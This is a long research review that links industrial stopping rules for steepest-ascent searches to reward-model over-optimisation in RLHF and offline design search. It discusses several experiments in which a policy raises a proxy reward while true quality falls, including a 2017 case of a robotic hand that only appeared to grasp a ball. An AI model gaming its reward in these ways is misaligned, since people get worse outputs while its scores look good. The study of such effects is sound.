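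Two calculation mistakes also affected the parabolic rules. The path should have raised one factor, U, by about 0.15 units per step, but it rose by 5, which put the path about 69 degrees away from steepest ascent. This alone would not spoil the comparison, because a stopping rule can work in any uphill direction. The second mistake, which is more serious, concerns the length of the fitted slope, 0.22. This is the expected gain from moving one coded unit in the steepest direction, but García-Nava and colleagues used it as the expected gain per step. The fitted plane predicts a gain of only 0.08 for each step they took. The rule was therefore set for a rise nearly three times too fast, and it treated the shortfall as curvature. With 0.08 in place of 0.22, the original parabolic rule would not have stopped within the 14 steps, and it too would have found the 6.37.

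The same problem recurs in a physical trial. *A Steepest Ascent Analysis Based on an Experimental Approach* (García-Nava, Plascencia-Barrera and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to make steel harder by changing the furnace temperature and the cooling time. The Myers-Khuri rule stopped the search after seven steps, having reached a Vickers hardness of 461. The enhanced parabolic rule stopped it after one step, at 456. Its starting slope was about 41 hardness units, the predicted gain from 45 extra seconds of cooling, but each step added only one second, for which the fitted plane predicted a gain of about 0.9. Because the rule was based on a rise of about 40, it treated an almost flat result as the far side of a peak.

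A fitted slope that noise has made too steep would have the same effect. With 100 factors, the fitted plane in the earlier example typically predicts about twelve times the true gain. The parabolic rule treats the fitted slope as exact, so it would probably stop almost immediately, while the response was still rising.

The steel trial also included a newer method, from *An adaptive sequential stopping rule for steepest ascent searches* by García-Nava and Rodríguez-Picón. It is based on the Wiener process, a mathematical description of a quantity that drifts while also moving at random. After each run, the experimenter records how much the response has changed and uses the last five changes to make Bayesian estimates of the drift and the size of the random movements. These estimates give an upper limit for the next response, and the search stops when even this limit offers no improvement.

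The rule reached a hardness of 461 in six steps, one fewer than Myers-Khuri, but one search isn't much evidence that it is better. It has a drift formula with three parameters and a fourth for the noise, although its inventors say that it adapts to the response without parametric assumptions. Five changes contain little information about four parameters, so the results could depend heavily on the assumptions put into the Bayesian calculation.

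### Searching in sequence or all at once

Other simulations compare whole search methods. Brooks (1959), in *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods*, tested four on several two-factor surfaces, with and without noise. Steepest ascent did best, followed by changing one factor at a time, a factorial grid of runs, and runs at random settings. The top two methods used earlier results to choose later runs, while the other two fixed every run in advance.

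This agrees with Box's experience at ICI. It also suggests that AI developers should collect some human judgements during training rather than collecting them all beforehand, though a search over two factors is very different from training a neural network.

Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, tested two sequential methods with up to eight factors. The first, evolutionary operation, makes small planned changes to a running process. Rutten's version runs a full two-level factorial experiment, fits a plane, moves a short way up the slope and repeats. The second, the simplex method, fits no plane. With two factors, it begins with three runs at the corners of a triangle, discards the worst and replaces it with its mirror image on the other side of the remaining two. With k factors, it uses k + 1 corners in the same way. Each move takes one run in the simplex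 method, while evolutionary operation with eight factors needs 256.

The true response was 200 minus 128 times the squared distance from the peak, and every factor ranged from −1 to +1. Each search started where the true response was 84.5 and succeeded if it found a setting with a true response of at least 190. Rutten varied the number of factors, the noise and the spacing of the runs, and repeated each combination 30 times, for a total of 10,080 searches. The table gives the median number of runs when the spacing was 5% of each factor's range. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true responses divided by the variance of the noise.

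| Factors | Signal-to-noise ratio | Evolutionary operation | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No noise | 24 | 17 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 172 | 195 (27 of 30 succeeded) |
| 8 | No noise | 768 | 77 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 768 | 948 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,024 | None succeeded |
| 8 | 10 | 2,560 | None succeeded |

With eight factors and no noise, the simplex method needed a tenth as many runs as evolutionary operation. Even a little noise removed this advantage. The simplex method chooses each move by comparing single results, so one lucky result can keep it circling around a poor setting. Evolutionary operation averages over all 256 runs to estimate each coefficient, so noise in any one result affects it much less.

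Spacing mattered as much as the choice of method. With eight factors and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, evolutionary operation needed 2,560 runs at 5% spacing and 512 at 10%. At 1% spacing, it never succeeded within the limit of 51,200 runs. As in the NIST example, closer spacing makes the slope estimate less precise, and here it also makes each move shorter.

Wide spacing had little downside on this surface, which has one smooth peak and no interactions. Rutten warns that wider spacing can cause a search to step over the peak and, in a working plant, can produce unsellable goods. These searches also did not use a stopping rule. The computer recorded a success as soon as the true response reached 190, but an experimenter with noisy results would not have known that it had.

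Most searches also need fewer than 256 experiments before each move. Rutten found that fractional designs substantially reduced the total number of experiments. These designs run only a selected part of the factorial, which can be as few as 16 runs with eight factors. In further simulations, the exact amount of data per move made little difference over a broad range, especially with many factors. A developer deciding how many judgements to collect in each round may have similar freedom, although nobody has tested this for reward models.

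### Stopping rules with human judgements

Unlike the angle-based rule, these rules need fresh human judgements at intervals along the path. They will not work on the reward model's score, because it can keep rising while the answers get worse.

In practice, the developer would save a copy of the policy every so often and ask people to compare its answers with those of the previous copy. A drop would mean that people preferred the newer copy less than half the time. Suppose each copy is a real improvement that people would prefer 55% of the time in the long run. With 100 comparisons per copy, the newer copy has about a 16% chance of appearing worse, and a developer who stopped at the first drop would have about an 82% chance of stopping too early within ten copies. With 400 comparisons per copy, the chance of stopping too early falls to about 20%. Engineers rely on clever stopping rules partly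 because each run is expensive. A developer who can pay for 4,000 judgements, 400 for each of ten copies, may get reasonable results from a simple rule.

The Myers-Khuri rule adapts easily to this kind of data. After a drop, the developer keeps the copy from before it and compares each later copy directly with that one. With 400 comparisons and κ = 10, the limits are about 46% and 54%. The developer stops training if people prefer the later copy less than 46% of the time and continues normally if they prefer it more than 54% of the time. If the result falls between these limits, the developer trains a little longer and compares again with the same saved copy. Here κ is a guess at the number of saved copies before quality peaks, so it depends on how often the developer saves one.

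Under the compromise rule, the developer compares each copy with the one saved two intervals earlier. Waiting for three drops uses three more rounds of judgements and some computing after the best copy, but nothing else is lost, because the developer can go back to an earlier copy.

The parabolic rules need numerical scores, which the developer could calculate from the preference rates with the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer would also have to space the copies evenly in whatever measure of distance the parabola uses. The original rule also needs the initial slope. Taking this from the reward model would repeat the mistake in the steel trial, because the reward model may predict a much larger gain than people see. It would be safer to estimate the slope from people's comparisons of the first few copies. The Wiener-process rule would need scores on the same scale and, because it would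 have only five changes to work from, enough judgements per copy to keep the noise small.

Whichever rule the developer uses, the copy with the highest measured score is probably ahead partly by luck, as the result of 6.37 probably was. Another round of judgements would show whether the lead is real, if it compared that copy with the ones saved just before and after it.

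## Experiments that optimise a learned reward against a simulated human judge

Statisticians can score a stopping rule on a simulated search because they wrote the formula for the true response. Nobody has a formula for what people think of a chatbot's answers, so AI researchers pick a large reward model, treat its scores as the truth, and call it the gold reward. They can then query it millions of times without paying human judges.

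### A large reward model in place of people

Most of these experiments follow a design by Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and recorded the gold score throughout. Training did not use the gold score, so the gold score could fall while the smaller model's score kept rising.

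The design measures how far a small reward model departs from a large "gold" one, so it misses the gold model's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues point to a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and others, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model fitted to those people's judgements would have given this behaviour a high score. The two models may also share errors that people would not make, because they are similar networks. Both problems would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

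A gold reward is also more consistent than people. In this experiment it labelled a given pair the same way every time, and its labels did not drift over the months of a project.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues optimised the chatbot with reinforcement learning, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates n answers to each question and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. They measured distance as d = √KL and looked for formulas that fitted the gold score.

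| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Best distance | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the best distance | α²/4β | β × best distance |
| Break-even distance | 2 × best distance | 2.7 × best distance |
| Share of the peak gain left at twice the best distance | None | 61% |

The first row comes from the paper, and the other rows follow from it by calculus. The best-of-n formula is the same parabola that described a curved industrial path, with α as the initial slope and 2β as the curvature. The reinforcement learning formula falls more gently after its peak, but it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

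The formulas came from trial and error, so their value depends on how well they predict new results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000.

In the runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By the formula, training for twice the ideal time would achieve about 61% of the available gain, and training for half the ideal time would achieve about 85%. That leaves a fairly wide margin for error, but the developer still has to know the ideal time to within a factor of two, and can't determine it from the small model's score.

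Larger reward models allowed longer training. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell steadily as the models grew. The distance at which gold reward peaks depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β moves the peak a long way. If α stays fixed and α/β rises from 3 to 4, that distance becomes 2.7 times as long and the gold reward there doubles.

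More data also helped reward models of every size, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

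At any given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the chatbot's score from the small reward model but not its gold score. It only made training settle sooner, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty gives developers a convenient way to stop at a chosen divergence but does not raise the gold score they can reach there.

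### The same peak without a separate reward model

Some developers train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the exp(reward/τ) formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Solving this formula for the reward gives each answer a reward of τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant for each question. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices.

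In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO still over-optimises, even though it avoids what seems to be the main cause, using a reward model to score unfamiliar answers. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries from the dataset.

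Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after training on a quarter of the comparisons. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods, and the largest model less than the smallest. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a parabola in d did about equally well, so these results don't show which shape is right.

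Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether a developer could find the peak from statistics recorded during training. For a model of a given size, the accuracy of the implied rewards had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries. The decline was visible only when a judge evaluated the summaries.

### Four rounds of new judgements

Gao and colleagues also calculated what re-querying ought to achieve. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and fits a new reward model to new comparisons before each one. If every round follows the same formula from its own starting point, the total gain is

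k × (d/k) × [α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Covering the best single-round distance in four rounds would then give 2.4 times the gain of covering it in one. The formula can't hold for very large k, since it implies unlimited gains. Gao and colleagues left testing it to others.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), and the gold reward model, which simulated the human judge, had 7 billion. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and they used the gold reward model to label the better one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every setup with eight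 random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score rose, then fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original kept a positive gold score even at high KL. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, but the improvements became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

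These shrinking gains don't match the formula, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the formula also assumes short rounds, and 6,000 steps took the first policy far beyond its peak.

The results of later rounds depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never got above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used new judgements and a new reward model. Long training had made the policy's answers much less varied, which left the algorithm few alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of the latest policy and the previous round's starting policy led to steady improvement, but the seeds that had over-optimised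 most did not recover.

NIST's engineer returned to the best point tested before starting the next experiment, while Wolf and colleagues' policies continued from a point well past the peak. Restarting from the original policy avoids the damage but loses the progress. The closest match to industrial practice would be to save copies of the policy during training and continue from the one the judge scored highest. Wolf and colleagues say that early stopping matters for any starting point other than the original policy.

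### Whether old judgements should count less

Wolf and colleagues also varied which comparisons they used to train each new reward model. Using all of them gave the highest gold scores, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest 1,000, or a sample of the same size drawn from every round, gave somewhat lower scores.

Part of this advantage comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons had 4,000 of them, while the others had 1,000. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models first became useful in this range, though the threshold may differ for other networks and instructions. But quantity can't explain the whole advantage, because the reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first-round model and still prevented the collapse. Those comparisons included answers from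 a policy that had already been through training, including the kind of answer an over-optimised policy gives. This result comes from four seeds instead of eight.

An engineer fitting a plane might reasonably do the opposite and drop the old runs. NIST's two slopes pointed in very different directions, and one plane fitted to both sets of runs would have matched neither region well. A neural network can fit both regions, so old comparisons do less harm.

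All this assumes that the judge hasn't changed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) covers judges whose preferences drift. The researchers weighted each comparison by γ raised to the power of its age, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9 and age measured in months, a ten-month-old comparison counts 35% as much as a new one, and a steady stream of comparisons never amounts to more than about ten months' worth of data. They simulated drift by replacing the reward model that acted as judge with another, suddenly or gradually. Their method did significantly better than methods that ignored the dates, and matched ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same.

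The two results are consistent. An old comparison is still correct and worth keeping when only the policy has changed, even if the outputs it compares are now unusual, but it may be wrong if the judge has changed. A developer could check whether human judgements have changed by asking people to judge some of the old pairs again, much as an engineer repeats an earlier setting to see whether the process has shifted. If the new verdicts differ from the old ones by more than people ordinarily disagree with each other, it is reasonable to give the old comparisons somewhat less weight.

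### Checking for a fall, or re-fitting on a schedule

According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most existing implementations of RLHF collect human preferences only once. Two experiments from 2026 compared ways of spreading preference collection over training.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a strong language model as the expert judge and a weaker one as both policy and reward model. In one task, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story and marked it out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded them. As a ceiling, they trained each policy directly on around 100,000 expert marks, which raised the average mark by 39 points for stories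 and 18 for plans. Training against the unimproved reward model, then reverting to the last checkpoint before the expert's marks began to fall, achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans.

Their first method is almost an industrial stopping rule. They improved the reward model by rewriting its instructions, using about ten of the expert's gradings. They then trained the policy for 50 steps and collected 100 expert gradings of its new answers. If the average grade had fallen by more than one standard deviation, they stopped and rewrote the instructions; otherwise they continued training. They watched for a fall because, like Wolf and colleagues, they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

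For stories, this achieved 35% of the possible gain with about 3,000 expert gradings, a fiftieth of what direct training needed. Nearly all of the improvement came before the second rewrite. Most of the gradings were used to check for a fall and to choose among candidate instructions, and very few were used to write them. The rule also responds only to a fall. Unlike a trust region, it doesn't compare the actual gain with the predicted gain, so it can't shorten the next stretch of training when the reward model has begun to overestimate gains.

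Their second method re-fitted the reward model's parameters on a fixed schedule, without waiting for a fall.

| Task and setting | Gradings before training | Steps between re-fits | New gradings per re-fit | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
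| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

Ye and Benton report that the results didn't depend much on the interval, within a reasonable range. The table alone can't confirm this, because the settings differ in several ways at once and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

When a reward model was trained to predict only the expert's marks, with as much data as in the heavy setting, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every re-fit. The reward models in the table, which had learned to write a critique before giving a mark, stayed reliable for hundreds of steps. Some of the difference may come from the reasoning that the critique allows and some from the extra information in the expert's comments. A re-fitting schedule that is safe for one reward model can therefore be much too slow for another.

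In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared schedules more directly. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. The simulator sampled each choice from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its choices were noisy, as people's are. The first schedule collected all the choices on responses from the original policy before training began. The second collected choices in batches of 25,600, using responses from the latest policy, and after each batch retrained everything from scratch on all the data so far. The third updated both the learned reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.

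Both versions that went back for new choices did much better than the one-off version. The third version did best when it also used a method for selecting informative questions. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it then matched the one-off version with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold advantage, with one million choices matching one billion. They got that figure by extending two fitted curves far beyond their training set of only 200,000 prompts. Slow growth for the one-off version would at least be consistent with the √(ln M) law for comparisons chosen in advance.

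The versions differed in more than timing. Asghari and colleagues tuned each one separately, and the continuous version also trained on the best and worst of sixteen answers to each prompt. Earlier forms of the continuous algorithm improved for a while and then got sharply worse, even though they received new choices in every batch. The researchers prevented this collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, so that the algorithm reinforced every answer slightly more than its score justified. A stale reward model is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for such collapses, and more human judgements may not fix them.

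The continuous version never restarted from the original policy. It succeeded where Wolf and colleagues' continuing policies failed, probably because each correction arrived before the policy had gone far wrong.

### Measuring the angle on the policy's own answers

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to tell how useful a reward model is before training against it. For each prompt, they took several of the policy's answers, subtracted the average score from each score, and calculated the correlation between the reward model's adjusted scores and the expert's. They then averaged the correlations over prompts.

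For a single prompt, this correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of scores, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 73 degrees. This angle resembles the one in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule but avoids one of that angle's drawbacks, because it is calculated only from answers that the current policy gives. To a first approximation, a small training step improves the true reward whenever the reward model's centred scores and the expert's have a positive average product.

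The correlation was a rough guide. Among reward models made in the same way, those with higher correlations generally trained better policies. The correlation fell during training, and fell faster for reward models that were easier to over-optimise. But in some later rounds it was still positive while the expert's marks were falling, possibly because the average weights every prompt equally, while a few prompts with widely spread scores can dominate the training. A reliable estimate took about 1,000 expert gradings, ten times as many as one of the checks for a fall in the marks, so a developer with a small budget may do better just to measure the response.

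### Using disagreement among reward models

A single reward model gives a score without a standard error. A common substitute is to train several models and measure how much their scores differ. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks, each with different random starting values, to one shared language model. For every prompt, the policy generated sixteen answers, which make 120 pairs. The algorithm chose the pair for which the 100 networks' predictions varied most and sent it to the simulated judge. One prompt asked for a comment to be classified as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

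This gave a large improvement over picking pairs at random. But Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing the answers on which the reward model's repeated grades varied most, or those on which its grades differed most from the expert's. They chose only five or ten examples to put into a prompt, and two prompts written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did. Asghari and colleagues made thousands of choices, so a small advantage in each could add up. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves that its rule for choosing comparisons keeps the total shortfall from the best policy within a bound that grows only polynomially with the parameters of the problem.

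Disagreement can also make training more cautious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes earlier methods that lower an answer's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it, or that check how closely the answer resembles the training data. These methods are loosely similar to Kleijnen and colleagues' lower confidence bound.

Wolf and colleagues tried two ways of combining the reward models from all rounds so far. Averaging the scores did no better than using the latest reward model alone. Taking the lowest score, so that an answer needed a high score from every model, worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with those of 70 million. With the larger reward models, both methods came close to the results from keeping all the data by the fourth round. However, scoring every answer with four models takes more computation than with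 one, and keeping all the data, the simpler method, was still at least as good.

Disagreement between reward models measures only the errors they don't share. If all the comparisons come from people who like long answers, every reward model will learn to score long answers higher, and the models will agree with each other.

### Re-fitting a judge on its own labels

New human judgements cost money, which is a reason to update the reward model without them. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested this with Scale-RAE, a system that both generates images and can assess whether an image matches a description. They trained it to raise its own assessments, then judged the results by the average score of three established image-scoring models that played no part in the training.

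In all five repetitions, the system's assessments rose while the outside scores fell. This happened even when Chen and Pan used a frozen copy of the original system as the judge. With the frozen judge, accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for, fell by 7.6 points. It fell by 9.4 points when the judge shared the parameters being trained, because training the generator then also changed the judge. On a fixed set of good and bad images, the shared judge's chance of ranking a good image above a bad one fell from 81% to 63%.

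The images still looked normal. A cat faced the viewer instead of the window, and a white truck became a van. The original system also assigned these images likelihoods within the normal range for its own images, so a limit based on that kind of distance would not have caught the problem.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the frozen judge's rank correlation with the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps, and between rounds they re-fitted the judge on the policy's latest images, using labels the judge itself had produced. The correlation recovered briefly after each re-fit, but the best correlation per round fell steadily from 0.50 to 0.19.

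When a judge labels its own training data, those labels can't reveal its errors. If it gives the van a high score for matching "truck", re-fitting reinforces the error. But the missing outside labels may not have been the only cause of the fall from 0.50 to 0.19, because new measurements help only if the re-fitting method can make use of them. In Ye and Benton's story-writing task, rewriting the reward model's instructions generally failed to restore the correlation to its starting level even with new expert gradings, while re-fitting the model's parameters with such gradings raised it sharply.

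*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had more success training a reward model on its own labels. During training, the model predicts the average score for each question. It labels answers that score well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, then learns from these labels and ignores the close cases. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with it also improved slightly.

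These results can be reconciled. Clear cases can make a mostly accurate reward model more consistent, which would explain a gain of about one point. The six benchmarks are fixed collections of answers, and they measure whether the reward model has improved in general, while Chen and Pan measured whether their judge was still right about the images that a changing policy was producing. Wang and colleagues don't show that self-labelling can correct a mistake that the reward model makes confidently. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations so that it can adapt as the policy changes. Those representations provide information about how the policy has changed, but not about what people think of its outputs.

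Chen and Pan's repair reintroduces a small amount of outside measurement. They let the judge adapt for the first 250 steps and then lock it. They also keep a second version that keeps adapting, and track how far its scores drift from the locked version's. When the drift is unusually large, they send three of the twelve images in a group to the outside judges. With a budget of one image in sixteen, they do this at about a quarter of the steps.

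The repaired system beat one that used outside scores for every image on both benchmarks. Requesting outside scores when drift was high also worked better than requesting them at a constant rate, especially when the budget was small. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of using disagreement between reward models to decide when to take a new measurement. The outside judges were software that could reply within a training step, whereas people would have to work in slower batches.

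### When a reward comes with a probability

A reward that estimated its own reliability accurately would make it easier to know when to ask again. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built one for mathematics problems. A 26-billion-parameter model reads a solution and gives the probability that its final answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions written by other language models, and then left the reward unchanged. They could check the probabilities against answer keys throughout training.

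Training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps on 5,584 problems raised its accuracy on a separate test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% with a random reward. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign that the model was learning to exploit it.

The probabilities were less reliable when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. The average predicted chance of being correct was 28%, but the true figure was 17%. The policy still improved by 1.9 points. They suggest re-fitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems, which would take far less work than training a new reward model.

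Here the reward became inaccurate because the questions changed, before the policy had moved very far. In industrial terms, this is like running the process on a different raw material. Developers who track only KL divergence from the starting policy would miss the change, because KL divergence measures changes in the answers, not in what users ask. The evidence that the reward is stable also comes from only one run of 100 steps for each setting, with a model made by the researchers' own company. Ye and Benton's critique-writing reward models lasted for several hundred steps between re-fits, and Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps, so it is unclear how long a calibrated reward would stay accurate under the same optimisation pressure.

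## Laboratory design experiments guided by learned models

Laboratory measurements can check a learned model's predictions. Protein engineers, for example, measure some variants of a protein and fit a neural network that predicts a property, such as binding strength, from the amino acid sequence. They then search for sequences with higher predicted values, make the most promising ones and measure those too. The network is as flexible as a reward model, but the engineers eventually measure the true response, as engineers do in a factory.

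### How a search leaves its data behind

A model can fit its data perfectly and still have a gradient that points in the wrong direction. Suppose a design has two features, x₁ and x₂, the true response is x₁ + x₂, and the two features are equal in every measured design. The data then determine only the sum of the two fitted coefficients, which must be 2. Gradient descent changes both coefficients by the same amount, so a fit that starts at the random values 4 and −4 ends at 5 and −3.

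This model predicts every measured design correctly, but steepest ascent on it raises x₁ and lowers x₂, a combination nobody has measured. The model predicts a gain of 5.8 per unit of distance. The true gain is 0.34, and the best direction would give 1.4. In practice the result can be worse, because features that always vary together often do so for a reason, and a design that breaks the pattern may not work at all.

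Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, found the same effect in real networks. They trained 100 networks, differing only in their random starting values, on measurements of nearly all the single and double mutants of GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. The networks' predictions agreed closely up to two mutations from the natural protein, where the data ended. Further out, the predictions diverged more and more, and some were too extreme to be believable.

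### Training a surrogate to be cautious

Researchers call a search that uses only existing measurements offline optimisation. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed training the network to give lower scores to the designs that a search would wrongly favour. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Pick a measured design.
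2. Starting there, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network, to reach a design that it may overrate.
3. Adjust the network to predict the measurement better, to lower its score for the design at the end of the ascent, and to raise its score for the measured design.
4. Return to step 1 with the adjusted network.

The network therefore minimises

average squared error + α × (average score after ascent − average score of measured designs)

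Without the last term, the network could reduce the penalty by lowering all its scores equally. After training, the search starts from the best measured design and takes the same number of steps, 50, so that it stays in the region where training lowered the scores.

If α is too small, the network still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search never moves beyond the designs in the data. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to keep the average predicted gain from the ascent below a fixed limit. After putting all measurements on a common scale, they used a limit of 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones, such as DNA sequences. They also prove that with a large enough α, the average predicted score of the designs the ascent reaches is no higher than their average true value. The proof relies on a simplified theory of neural networks, and the automatic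 adjustment doesn't guarantee an α that large.

When the method is applied to a plane fitted to a balanced factorial experiment in coded units, it reduces the predicted gains but leaves the direction of steepest ascent unchanged. On a plane, the predicted gain from a fixed number of ascent steps is proportional to the squared length of the slope, so the penalty shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. A neural network is flexible enough to predict lower scores for unfamiliar designs while barely changing its predictions near the data. Any improvement in direction has to come from this flexibility.

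### What caution gained on eight design problems

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared offline methods on eight problems. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over eight repetitions. "Lowest of five" means gradient ascent on the lowest prediction from five networks.

| Problem | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | Lowest of five | Conservative model |
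|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Drug molecules | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Neural network layout | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Superconductors | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Shape of "Ant" robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Shape of "D'Kitty" robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Controller for "Hopper" robot | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.06 |

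Plain gradient ascent did very well on the shorter DNA sequences, but on four of the eight problems its result was worse than the best design already in the data. For Ant, the search started from the 128 best measured shapes, and after 200 steps of ascent even the best of the 128 was usually much worse than the best starting shape.

The conservative model was the only one of the ten methods tested whose average result beat the best existing design on every problem, although its lead on neural network layouts was well within the variation between repetitions. On superconductors, its conservatism eliminated most of the gain that plain ascent achieved. Trabucco and colleagues also found that plain ascent was sensitive to the number of steps. Choosing that number well requires some measurements during the ascent, which offline optimisation does not allow.

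Only the two DNA problems use laboratory measurements as the true score. Computer simulations score the robots, and another learned model scores the drug molecules and superconductors. The drug and superconductor results therefore have the same weakness as experiments with a gold reward.

More recent methods try other ways to keep the search reliable. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) compares several of them. DEMO uses a generative model to pull proposed designs back towards the data. Match-Opt trains the surrogate's gradient directly to match improvements in the data. A third method learns to rank designs without predicting their exact values, and *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) also treats the problem as ranking. But the original difficulty remains. According to *Rethinking Learnability in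 Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), methods that search a fitted surrogate depend critically on its reliability at the designs the search visits.

### Testing the designs that the model picks

Engineers often judge a surrogate by its accuracy on measured designs held back from training. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that this can be badly misleading. A surrogate can explain almost all the variation in the true response and still lead a search to the worst candidate, because the search uses only the top of the surrogate's ranking.

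They also calculate a limit on how much a surrogate can be expected to overestimate the best result of a search. Even an unbiased surrogate usually overestimates the candidate that looks best. If its errors average zero and have a typical size of σ, the expected overestimate for the best-looking of N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N), which is 4.3σ for 100 candidates and 8.0σ for ten million.

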